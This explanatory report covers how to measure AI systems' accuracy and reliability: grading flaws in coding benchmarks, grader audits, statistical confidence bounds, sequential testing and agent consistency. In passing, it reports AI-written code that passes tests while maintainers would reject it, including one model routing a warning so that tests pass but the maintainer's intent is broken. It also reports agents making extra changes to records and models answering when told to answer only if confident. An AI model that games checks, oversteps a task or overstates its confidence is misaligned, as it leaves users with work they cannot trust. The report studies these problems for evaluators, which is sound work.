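A proof checker, such as the program Lean, verifies that every step of a proof follows from accepted axioms and earlier results. It accepts wrong answers mainly when the formal statement being proved doesn't match the original question. For example, if a question asks about all whole numbers but its Lean translation covers only even numbers, a valid proof of the translation will pass without answering the question. The tester must also check that the proof doesn't rely on extra, unproved assumptions. How often these faults occur depends on the person or model that wrote the statement, so no single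 error rate applies to proof checking in general.

A proof checker rejects any proof it can't read, including a correct one written in ordinary mathematical prose. Somebody first has to translate the proof into a formal language, and AI has made this much faster. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

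### Code that passes its tests but isn't good enough

Software tests can accept many different solutions, so they are more flexible than matching rules. But faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected correct code, and maintainers who reviewed AI-written changes to the benchmark's projects found a lot of unsatisfactory code that had passed the tests.

Those four maintainers judged 296 changes, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Five models wrote the changes, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the oldest, to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest, and 265 of the changes had passed the tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each one into the project's main code, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and would have merged only 68% of them.

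The researchers therefore divided the AI merge rates by 0.68, so that 100% meant doing as well as the accepted human work. On this scale, the models' merge rates were still about 24 percentage points below their test scores, and about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Some rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the program or failed to fix the original problem.

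The maintainers also looked at 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. The tests had rejected a valid change for only one of those problems. With so few problems, the true share with this fault could easily be 10% or more, and OpenAI's audit found many more faults among problems that its model kept failing.

The models had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a change after a reviewer's comments. The models are also old by now. The study shows that a test score overstated how much of the code was ready to use, but not that the models couldn't write better code.

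### FrontierCode

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark around whether a project's maintainer would merge a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They marked some of the grading criteria as blockers, meaning that they would not merge a change that failed one. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

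Besides running ordinary tests, the graders check whether a change touches files it has no reason to touch. They also run the AI system's own new tests on the original, faulty code, because tests that pass there can't detect the fault. A model adapts the benchmark's tests to the names the system chose, so that good solutions aren't rejected over a function's name. Another model grades the quality of the code, so this part of the score depends on that model's judgment.

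One task asks for a single function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line of a long warning through the new function and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The program prints the same message either way, so a test of its output would have passed. But the maintainer made this a blocker, because the message would be split if someone later changed where the function sends warnings.

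Lu and colleagues report a false positive rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. Elsewhere in the announcement, they use the same figure for all misclassifications, which would include false rejections. Either way, the figure is relative to a benchmark with serious faults, so a buyer can't tell from it how many errors remain.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) describes the new version, which draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blocking criteria. The benchmark now puts more weight on requirements a competent programmer would infer, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1, while the Chinese model Kimi K3 dropped from 44.2% to 17.7%. The tasks changed along with the criteria, so stricter grading may explain only part of the drops.

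Claude Fable 5.2 now has the best score, 49.1%, according to a comparison that Anthropic published on November 9 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8% and Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%, though Carbon ran at medium effort and Fable at a much higher setting. Solutions that clear every blocker can still lose points for style, so 49.1% is not the share of Fable's changes that a maintainer would merge. The share that clears every blocker is at least 49.1% and probably higher.

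### What a narrow check can certify

A test-based figure can still be true and useful. If a system passes the hidden tests on 80% of a stated kind of task, a certifier can accurately report that result, even if maintainers would reject half of the passing code. The figure becomes misleading when a brochure presents it as the share of bugs the system fixes.

Narrow checks also tend to be more repeatable. A well-built test usually gives the same result every time, while the maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had once accepted. A software buyer might reasonably ask for a large sample graded by tests and a smaller one that its own engineers review.

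The insurer's certificate is also narrow, covering only the main diagnosis code. It doesn't cover secondary diagnoses or whether System A should have sent an unclear record back to the doctor. If the insurer needs either assessed, it has to add it to the scoring rule or test it separately.

### Auditing a grader

Overall agreement with human graders is a poor measure of a grader. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of using models to judge whether a document supported everything in a response. With one set of instructions, GPT-4o agreed with the human verdict on 84% of about 400 responses, but most of the responses were good, and it accepted 98% of the bad ones. With different instructions, its overall agreement fell to 81%, but it accepted only 32% of the bad responses. It also rejected 17% of the good ones, up from 1%. The models are old, but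 when most outputs are right, any grader can have high overall agreement and still accept most of the wrong ones.

An audit should therefore measure both error rates:

1. Write down the scoring rule and save all the grader's verdicts before anybody rechecks them.
2. Draw one random sample from the passes and another from the failures. If there are few failures, take them all.
3. Have two qualified people grade each output by the written rule without seeing the grader's verdict. A third person settles disagreements.
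4. Weight the results so that each sample counts in proportion to the group it came from.
5. Report the share of wrong outputs that the grader accepted and the share of right outputs that it rejected, with the number of outputs checked.
6. Try to fool the grader with a lazy wrong answer, then give it an unusual right one. FrontierCode's task writers do both.

Suppose the program that grades System A reads only the first code in each output. It passes 945 records and fails 55 (the figures are again invented). The insurer's coders recheck 200 of the passes and all of the failures. Two of the rechecked passes should have failed, because the system gave the right code and then a second, different one. Five of the failures should have passed, because the system first mentioned a code that it later ruled out.

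Two of the 200 rechecked passes were wrong, which suggests about nine wrong passes among all 945. Adding the 50 genuine failures gives about 59 wrong outputs, of which the grader accepted about 16%. It rejected about 0.5% of the right ones. A grader can therefore be wrong on only 1% of its passes and still miss a sixth of the system's mistakes. Since the 16% depends on two records, the insurer should recheck more of the passes before relying on that figure.

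## Turning test results into a certified average

The certified level has to be below the test score, by an amount that depends on how many records the tester used, how the tester drew them, and whether anybody looked at the results before deciding to stop testing.

Suppose the insurer is considering System B, a cheaper coding system than System A. The contract requires the system to code at least 90% of outpatient records correctly. The tester draws 500 records at random, and System B gets 460 of them right, or 92% (the figures are again invented). The tester must decide whether this result is enough to certify 90% with at most a 5% chance of error. The calculations below assume that the key and the grader are correct, since an AI judge's mistakes need a separate correction.

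### The standard error and the lower bound

Let q be the true share of records that System B codes correctly. Each record in the sample scores 1 with probability q and 0 with probability 1 − q. The variance of a score is its average squared distance from the mean:

q(1 − q)² + (1 − q)q² = q(1 − q)

If the records are independent, the average of n scores has a variance of q(1 − q)/n. The square root of that is the standard error (SE), which measures how much the test score typically varies from one random sample to the next. The tester doesn't know q and uses the observed share, p, in its place:

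SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.92 × 0.08/500) ≈ 0.0121

That is about 1.2 percentage points. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores follows roughly a bell-shaped normal distribution, which has 95% of its values within 1.96 standard errors of the center. This gives the usual 95% confidence interval:

p ± 1.96 × SE = 92% ± 2.4 points, or 89.6% to 94.4%

The interval divides its 5% chance of error between two mistakes, putting the accuracy too high and putting it too low. A buyer isn't harmed if the system turns out better than the certificate states, so a certificate needs only a lower bound. It can spend the whole 5% on that side, which reduces the multiplier from 1.96 to 1.645:

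p − 1.645 × SE = 0.92 − 0.01996 ≈ 0.9000

System B seems to pass, though only in the fifth decimal place.

### The exact test

With a result this close, the tester should check it without the normal approximation. If System B were right exactly 90% of the time, how often would it get at least 460 records out of 500? The binomial distribution gives the answer, where C(500, k) is the number of ways to choose k records from 500:

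P = Σ C(500, k) × 0.9^k × 0.1^(500 − k), for k from 460 to 500, ≈ 0.08

This probability is the p-value. A system exactly at the threshold would do at least this well in about one in 13 tests, and the certificate allows only one in 20. System B therefore fails. It would have needed 462 correct records to pass.

The two methods disagree mainly because the normal formula uses the observed error rate of 8% to calculate the standard error. At the threshold, the error rate would be 10% and scores would vary more, with a standard error of 1.34 points instead of 1.21. A tester using the normal formula would certify a system whose true accuracy is exactly 90% in about 8% of tests.

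An exact test can also produce a lower bound, called the Clopper-Pearson bound. It is the true accuracy at which a result of 460 or better would have a probability of exactly 5%. For System B, this is 89.7%. In *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) used the same method to certify AI agents that choose among software tools. They reported upper bounds to show that the agents could not be doing well once misleading tools entered the pool. In their two hardest tests, the bounds fell to about 20%. They preferred the exact method because it doesn't depend on a large sample.

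The insurer's best estimate for System B is still 92%, so it shouldn't conclude that the system is below 90%. But 500 records are too few to rule out that the system scored this high by chance.

### Small tests

The normal formula gets worse as tests get smaller. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for systems whose true accuracy they had set, and counted how often each kind of interval contained that accuracy. With 100 questions, the normal formula's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, built by resampling the observed results thousands of times, also fell short of 95%.

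The formula fails completely when a system makes no mistakes. If p is 1, p(1 − p) is zero, and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%. This can easily happen on a test as short as the 20-question tool-use benchmark that Bowyer and colleagues use as an illustration. The exact lower bound for 20 right answers out of 20 is 86%, since 0.86^20 is about 0.05. Certifying 90% would require at least 29 questions, all answered correctly.

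The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval both performed well in the simulations. The Wilson interval works out the standard error separately for each possible true accuracy instead of using the observed one. The Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that every accuracy from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Bowyer and colleagues recommend both over the Clopper-Pearson interval, which tends to be wider than necessary.

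That is good advice for estimating accuracy, but a certificate needs a stricter guarantee. A Wilson interval's error rate is roughly the stated rate on average but can exceed it at particular true accuracies, whereas the exact bound's error rate never does. If the certificate says the chance of error is "at most 5%", the exact bound is the safer choice. System B fails either way, since its one-sided Wilson bound is 89.8%.

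### How many records to test

Before paying for a test, the insurer should ask how likely a good system is to pass it. If System B is truly right 92% of the time, it has only about a 41% chance of getting the 462 records it needs out of 500. The approximate number of records for an 80% chance is

n = [(1.645 × √(q₀(1 − q₀)) + 0.84 × √(q₁(1 − q₁))) / (q₁ − q₀)]²

where q₀ is the threshold, q₁ is the system's true accuracy, and 0.84 is the normal distribution's value for an 80% chance. With a threshold of 90% and a true accuracy of 92%, this gives

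n = [(0.494 + 0.228) / 0.02]² ≈ 1,300

An exact test needs slightly more, about 1,350. The number depends heavily on how far the system is above the threshold, because the formula squares that gap:

| True accuracy of the system | Records needed for an 80% chance of certifying 90% |
|---|---|
| 91% | 5,400 |
| 92% | 1,300 |
| 93% | 560 |
| 95% | 180 |

At 20 minutes of senior coders' time per record, 1,300 records take about 430 hours and 5,400 take 1,800. For a system at 91%, it may take less work to agree on a threshold of 88% than to prove 90%. The insurer and the provider have to set the threshold before they see the results, because afterward they can always choose one low enough for the system to pass.

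Choosing between System A and System B requires a different calculation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends giving both systems the same questions and analyzing the difference in their scores on each one. Hard questions tend to lower both scores, and subtracting one from the other cancels much of that shared effect. In Miller's worked example, a test needs about 969 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three points.

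Published rankings often contain smaller gaps. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalyzed the scores of nine models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions. For three of the eight pairs of neighbors in the ranking, the difference could have been due to chance. Chandrahas had only the total scores, and comparing the models question by question might have separated more of them. The paper also presents a free software library that calculates Wilson and exact confidence intervals and the sample sizes needed for comparisons.

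### Records that come in groups

All these formulas assume independent records. Suppose the tester, to save time, had asked 50 clinics for ten records each. Records from one clinic share doctors, templates and abbreviations, so a system that misreads one is more likely to misread the others. Ten such records carry less information than ten from different clinics.

Miller's paper, from November 2024, brought a remedy from the social sciences into the evaluation of language models: the clustered standard error. It adds a term for every pair of records from the same group:

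SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − p)(sⱼ − p)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores of two different records from one clinic, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If the system tends to get both right or both wrong, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the scores within a clinic are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out.

Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the standard error about tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which translates the same mathematics problems into several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only slightly, from 0.46 to 0.51. Since precision improves only with the square root of the sample size, a threefold increase in the error means that the DROP questions gave about as much precision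 as a ninth as many independent questions would have.

If grouping merely doubled System B's standard error, to 2.4 points, the lower bound would be

92% − 1.645 × 2.43 ≈ 88.0%

The 500 records would give about as much information as 125 independent ones. A test would need about 5,200 records instead of 1,300 to have an 80% chance of certifying a system at 92%.

A tester can predict the damage with a quantity from survey research called the design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance:

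design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of records per group, and ρ is the correlation between scores in the same group. ρ is 0 if records from one clinic are no more alike than any others, and 1 if the system gets each clinic's records either all right or all wrong. With ten records per clinic, a ρ of one third gives a design effect of 4, which doubles the standard error.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this on real results. GSM-Symbolic contains school mathematics problems, with many versions written from each template. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, a small model's score varied with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten versions of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% interval didn't widen to match, and it contained the true score only about half the time. The correlation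 was about 0.74 between versions of the same template, but typically only 0.034 between tasks from the same software project in SWE-bench Verified, so grouping did much less harm in that benchmark. Still, 40 tasks from two projects gave an estimate only as precise as about 26 tasks drawn at random.

Clustered methods also fail when there are few groups, because the test contains little information about how much groups differ. In Qiu's experiments, intervals built by resampling whole projects contained the true score 53% of the time with two projects and never with one. When Qiu instead estimated ρ from earlier tests and widened the ordinary interval accordingly, the intervals contained the true score close to 95% of the time. A tester with records from a single clinic would need similar outside evidence.

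The choice of formula still matters after the adjustment. In simulations in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), the normal interval remained too narrow on grouped data, while adjusted Wilson intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. The adjustment includes replacing the real sample size with the effective one. Using 125 instead of 500 gives System B a Wilson bound of about 87%.

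The insurer can avoid most of this by drawing records one at a time from the complete list for the year. Some will still come from the same clinic, but the sample represents the stated population and the ordinary standard error applies. If the insurer wants the figure to cover clinics it hasn't dealt with yet, it has to treat clinics as groups again.

### Running the same record several times

An AI system may give the same record different codes on different runs, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. The tester can run each record K times and average the scores, which changes the variance of the overall result to

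(V_between + V_within/K)/n

V_between is the variance between records, which arises because some are harder than others, and V_within is the average variance between runs on the same record. More runs reduce only V_within. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, a second run cuts the total variance by a third, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

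Real tests may gain much less from repetition. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, which left little randomness to average out. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. The study used one benchmark and a setting that kept the models' randomness fairly low, so other tests could benefit more.

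Counting each run as a new record is a serious mistake. Suppose the tester runs System B three times on the same 500 records and gets 1,380 right codes out of 1,500. The normal formula would then give a lower bound of 90.8%, and the system would appear to pass comfortably, although the tester has seen no new records. When Zhou and colleagues pooled five runs per problem this way, the intervals were only about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems. The tester should average the runs for each record, then calculate the standard error from the 500 averages.

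Repeating runs on the same problem can still be worthwhile when answer keys are expensive. Zhou and colleagues calculated that, in their data, it becomes worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 runs. Each new record takes the insurer 20 minutes of skilled work, and another run probably costs far less, so a few runs per record make sense. Repeated runs also show how consistent the system is.

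Miller advises against turning down the model's temperature, the setting that controls its randomness, as a shortcut, because this changes the model's behavior and can even increase the variance between questions. If the insurer will use the system at its normal temperature, a certificate obtained at a lower one describes a different system.

### What NIST's mixed models add

Averaging the scores ignores what the tester may know about the questions. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report numbered AI 800-3, used that information through generalized linear mixed models. A simple version looks like this:

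log(P/(1 − P)) = ability of the system + easiness of the question

P is the probability that the system answers the question correctly. The model treats each question's easiness as a random draw from a wider population, which lets the tester estimate generalized accuracy. It uses all the results together to estimate how much questions vary in easiness, rather than estimating each question in isolation.

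The researchers tried the method on simulated data and on 22 leading models' answers to three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science), BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). Its estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the simple averages but had narrower confidence intervals. According to NIST, the wider interval from a simple average is also valid for generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, the usual interval is too wide because it includes uncertainty about which questions are chosen, even though the questions are already fixed.

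Mixed models also estimate how hard each question is. On GPQA-Diamond, these estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers assigned. An unexpectedly hard question may have a wrong answer in the key, so the estimates can help a tester decide which questions to recheck.

The method can also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on a single question. A set of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading small tables and judging whether arguments were valid. On the table task, the models were more consistent when asked the same question again, but their accuracy varied more from question to question. A tester would therefore gain more from adding new questions on the table task and from repeating questions on the argument task.

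These benefits depend on extra assumptions. The tester must choose a formula linking ability and difficulty to the chance of a right answer, and a distribution for the difficulties. If either choice is poor, the narrower interval may be wrong. NIST points out that the method offers some ways to check these assumptions, but a buyer may find them hard to judge. The exact test is easier to defend for the insurer, which has a simple random sample and a pass-or-fail threshold. A mixed model would be more useful to a laboratory that gives many systems the same questions.

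### Stopping when the result looks good

After System B fails with 460 out of 500, its provider might suggest testing more records until it passes. If the tester draws a fresh 500 and ignores the first result, a borderline system gets two chances to pass. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing it, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%. A provider that publishes the best of several scores gains a similar advantage.

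Checking after every few records is worse, because scores fluctuate and the tester can stop at a lucky moment. Ramdas and Wang (2024) explain in *Hypothesis testing with e-values* that a tester who keeps adding data until the p-value falls below 5% will typically succeed eventually, even if there is no real effect. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reports a simulation of a trial with two groups of pupils and no real difference between them. Researchers who looked at the data 100 times and used the usual 5% rule would have announced a difference in 37.6% of runs.

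There are methods that allow any number of looks. They work like a bet. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that System B is right more than 90% of the time. Each right code multiplies the money by 0.92/0.90, or about 1.022, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.08/0.10, or 0.8. If the true accuracy is exactly 90%, the bet is fair:

0.9 × (0.92/0.90) + 0.1 × (0.08/0.10) = 1

If the accuracy is lower, the gambler loses money on average. In a fair or losing game, the chance of turning $1 into $20 is at most one in 20, however long the gambler plays. The tester can therefore check the gambler's money after every record and certify System B as soon as it reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of certifying it wrongly.

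After 460 right codes and 40 wrong ones, the gambler has only about $3.27, so System B isn't certified yet, but the tester may add more records. A system that is truly right 92% of the time would reach $20 after about 1,270 records on average, although some tests would take much longer. One that is right 95% of the time would need about 310. A sample fixed in advance could certify the 95% system with fewer records, but only if the tester had guessed its accuracy beforehand.

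To get an interval instead of a verdict, the tester bets against every possible accuracy and keeps the values whose bets have not reached $20. This interval is anytime-valid, meaning its guarantee holds whenever the tester stops. An ordinary interval's guarantee holds only for a sample size chosen in advance, as Hsu and Shekhar (2026) note in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*.

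*CELEUS* (2026) presents a method that uses such bets and tries to use fewer labels, the right answers or human judgments needed to score outputs. The system under test first processes a large pool of tasks. A smaller model helps to predict which outputs are wrong, and the method checks outputs more often where these predictions seem least reliable. It then weights each checked output to compensate for its chance of selection, so that checking doubtful cases more often doesn't bias the average.

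In a simulation with an intended error rate of 5%, an earlier method, Cer-Eval, missed the true value 16.1% of the time at its stopping point, compared with 2.1% for CELEUS. On three real benchmarks, CELEUS reached an interval five points wide with 54% to 62% fewer labels than a standard anytime-valid method that picks questions at random. On MMLU, it needed 3,242 labels instead of 8,144.

This saving is relative to another method that permits early stopping. If the tester fixes the number of questions in advance, an ordinary 95% interval of the same width needs at most about 1,540 independent questions, so the option to stop at any time increased the number of labels needed here. CELEUS must also allow for the chance that the pool is unusual. With a pool of 1,000 records and its standard settings, this adds 4.7 points on each side of the interval, which makes a five-point interval impossible.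 With 100,000 records it adds about half a point, but System B would have to code all 100,000 before the coders checked any.

On synthetic data, Hsu and Shekhar compared several rules for selecting questions and found that picking them uniformly at random sometimes worked best.

Some tools stop testing when the estimate is precise enough, whatever its value. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes one from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In nine trial settings, each with about 200 questions and ten planned runs per question, the tool would have skipped 57% to 97% of the runs. Its scores differed from the full-test scores by 0.6 percentage points on average. This helps avoid wasted computation, but Pilditch compared each shortened test with the full test on the same questions. That comparison doesn't establish how often the tool's interval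 would miss a system's true accuracy on new questions, which is the error rate a certificate has to state.

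## What the average says about a single answer

If a system is right 90% of the time, the insurer can expect about 100 wrong codes in the next thousand records but doesn't know which ones. The 90% applies to a record drawn at random. For the particular record on a clerk's screen, the chance that the code is right may be much higher or much lower.

Suppose two more coding systems, C and D, both average 90% (their figures are invented). System C is always right on the same 90% of records and always wrong on the rest. System D has a 90% chance of being right on every record, independently on each run. A test that runs each record once doesn't distinguish between them. But if the tester picks a record at random and runs it eight times, the chance that all eight answers are right is 90% for System C and only 43% for System D (0.9^8).

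Researchers use two measures for repeated runs. If p is a system's chance of success on a particular task, and E again stands for the average over tasks, then

pass^k = E[p^k] (all k runs succeed)

pass@k = 1 − E[(1 − p)^k] (at least one of k runs succeeds)

Pass@k and pass^k both equal ordinary accuracy when k is 1. For a system that averages 90%, pass^8 can range from 43% to 90%, so the average alone is a poor measure of consistency.

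Running a system several times and taking the most common answer helps System D. A majority of three runs is right 97.2% of the time, and a majority of five 99.1%. Taking a majority doesn't help System C, because its runs all agree even when they are wrong. Finding out what its failures have in common would help. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that failures on a fixed set of tasks allow a targeted remedy, while unpredictable failures don't. If System C fails only on blurred scans, the insurer can send those to its own coders.

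Voting can also make results worse. If a system gives the right code for a difficult record 40% of the time and the same wrong code the other 60%, a majority vote of three answers is right only 35% of the time.

### Consistency in practice

Real systems fall between C and D. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 507 simulated business tasks, such as updating an auto insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. Programs then checked the company's records, and a model failed if it had made a wrong or extra change.

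Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single attempts and on all 20 attempts for 47.5% of the tasks. If its chance of success were the same on every task, it would almost never have succeeded 20 times in a row, so it must be highly reliable on some tasks and poor on others. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, averaged 51.7%. It succeeded every time on 11% of the tasks, never on another 11%, and sometimes on the remaining 78%. Many failed runs ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the records, so a user might not have noticed anything wrong.

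A provider can make an inconsistent system look good by quoting pass@k. On the 17 engineering tasks in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5 scored 96.5% on pass@3 but 77.1% on pass^3. The higher figure is useful to a buyer who can easily tell which of three attempts worked. The insurer can't do that with diagnosis codes unless a coder codes the record again.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google measured the consistency of 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variations in wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

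The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The stricter measure, family pass^4, requires consistent success across repeated runs and close variations of a question. The five averaged 86% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%, and another model scored 18.6%. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each attempt would get four in a row right about 89% of the time. A drop of about this size can therefore result from small error rates adding up, and doesn't show that the best models are unusually erratic.

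The scores also don't estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the researchers kept only original questions that at least one of five models got wrong in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those questions than with text questions. This matters more to an insurer whose records are scanned images than to one whose records are typed.

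### Measuring the reliability of agents

Repeating the same task doesn't show how a system copes with changes, or how bad its failures are. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, proposed twelve measures in four groups, drawing on fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

| Group | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | How much success, the actions taken and the cost vary between runs of the same task |
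| Robustness | Accuracy after tool faults, changed data formats or reworded instructions, as a share of normal accuracy |
| Predictability | How well the agent's stated confidence matches its results |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks set rules, and how serious the violations are |

The measure of consistency of success averages (2p̂ − 1)² over the tasks, where p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if every run has the same result and 0 if half of them succeed. With enough runs, System C would score 1 and System D about 0.64. A system that always fails would also score 1, so a buyer needs to see the accuracy as well.

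The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks, with five runs of each. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but overall reliability improved only a little, and hardly at all on the general tasks. Most models handled tool faults well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Results varied between runs even though the researchers set the temperature to zero where they could.

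Twenty-six tasks is a small sample, and another study found larger gains in consistency. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested two models on tracing the root causes of failures, running each model three times. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher for the stronger model, Sol, than for the weaker one, Luna. But the share solved in some runs and not others fell from 32–36% with Luna to 7–8% with Sol.

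Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall score because an average can hide a rare catastrophe. They also argue that how reliable an agent must be depends on whether anybody checks its work. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if its output takes effect without review.

The predictability measures are the most useful for deciding whether to trust a single answer. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy, so about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be right. Discrimination is the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence score than a wrong one. A system that gives every answer 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help anyone find the mistakes. In the study, recent models were much better calibrated. Discrimination generally improved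 on the customer service tasks but not on the general ones.

Errors in the answer key distort these measures too. The customer service benchmark originally had 50 tasks, 24 of which contained errors. When the researchers removed the faulty tasks, predictability improved for nearly all the agents, because the benchmark no longer marked some of their confident right answers wrong.

### Answering only when confident

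If a system's confidence has good discrimination, the insurer can accept only the codes above a threshold and send the other records to its coders. Coverage is the share of records that the system handles. Raising the threshold usually lowers coverage and raises accuracy on the records that remain. For System A, the results on the thousand test records might look like this (again invented):

| Minimum confidence | Coverage | Wrong codes accepted | Accuracy on accepted codes |
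|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 55 | 94.5% |
| 0.80 | 90% | 27 | 97.0% |
| 0.95 | 70% | 7 | 99.0% |
| 0.99 | 40% | 2 | 99.5% |

For a coder who takes ten minutes per record and makes no mistakes, the first step up means handling the 100 records with the lowest confidence. This takes about 17 hours and prevents 28 errors, or 36 minutes per error. Moving from 0.95 to 0.99 takes another 50 hours and prevents only five more errors, or ten hours per error.

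A certificate for such a system should state the threshold, the coverage and the accuracy on accepted codes. If the tester had chosen a threshold of 0.95 in advance, the exact lower bound on accuracy for the 700 accepted codes would be about 98.1%. If the tester chose it after looking at the table, the tester needs fresh records to certify the result. Either way, the bound applies to the average over the accepted records, and some of them will be much riskier than others.

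Language models often guess when they could decline to answer. Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that models answer without tools. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe how they tell each model to answer only if it is confident. They define the hallucination rate as

incorrect answers / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

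The denominator leaves out every question the model got right. A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the remaining questions, not that half of all its answers are wrong.

The current version has 3,000 private questions, which each model answers once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The first four rates below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), and the last two from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The Claude and GPT models ran at maximum effort.

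| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |

A low hallucination rate doesn't mean a model knows the most. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, against 48% for Argon. Leaving aside partially correct answers, these figures imply that Carbon answered about 63% of the questions and was right on 93% of those, while Argon answered about 50% and was right on 96%. Claude Opus 5.5 had an overall score of 48 (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) and a hallucination rate of 50%, which works out at about 65% right and 17% wrong. It got more questions right than either Gemini model, but only about 79% of its answers were right.

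A buyer who can easily check answers may accept the extra wrong ones to get the extra right ones. An insurer that acts on the codes without checking them would probably prefer the more cautious model. The insurer would still have to test that model on its own records, with the coding manual available, because AA-Omniscience measures recall without any reference material.

### Conformal prediction

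A system's own statements of confidence can be badly wrong. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked small models that are now old to estimate quantities such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. The models had to give ranges that would contain the answer, to the nearest power of ten, with a stated probability. Their 99% ranges contained it only about 65% of the time. GPT-4o mini did about equally badly whether it was asked for 90% or 99% ranges.

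Conformal prediction corrects for this by measuring how far off the system was on past cases. Epstein and colleagues used it to widen the ranges, and the adjusted 99% ranges contained the answer about 99% of the time. The same idea can give the insurer a short list of codes for each record. Suppose System A gives every possible code a confidence between 0 and 1, and the insurer wants lists that contain the right code 95% of the time:

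1. The tester draws 999 records at random, and senior coders establish the right codes.
2. For each record, the tester calculates an error score, which is 1 minus the confidence that the system gave to the right code.
3. The tester sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes number 950, because 0.95 × (999 + 1) = 950. Suppose this score is 0.88.
4. For each new record, the system lists every code with a confidence of at least 0.12, since those codes have an error score of 0.88 or less.

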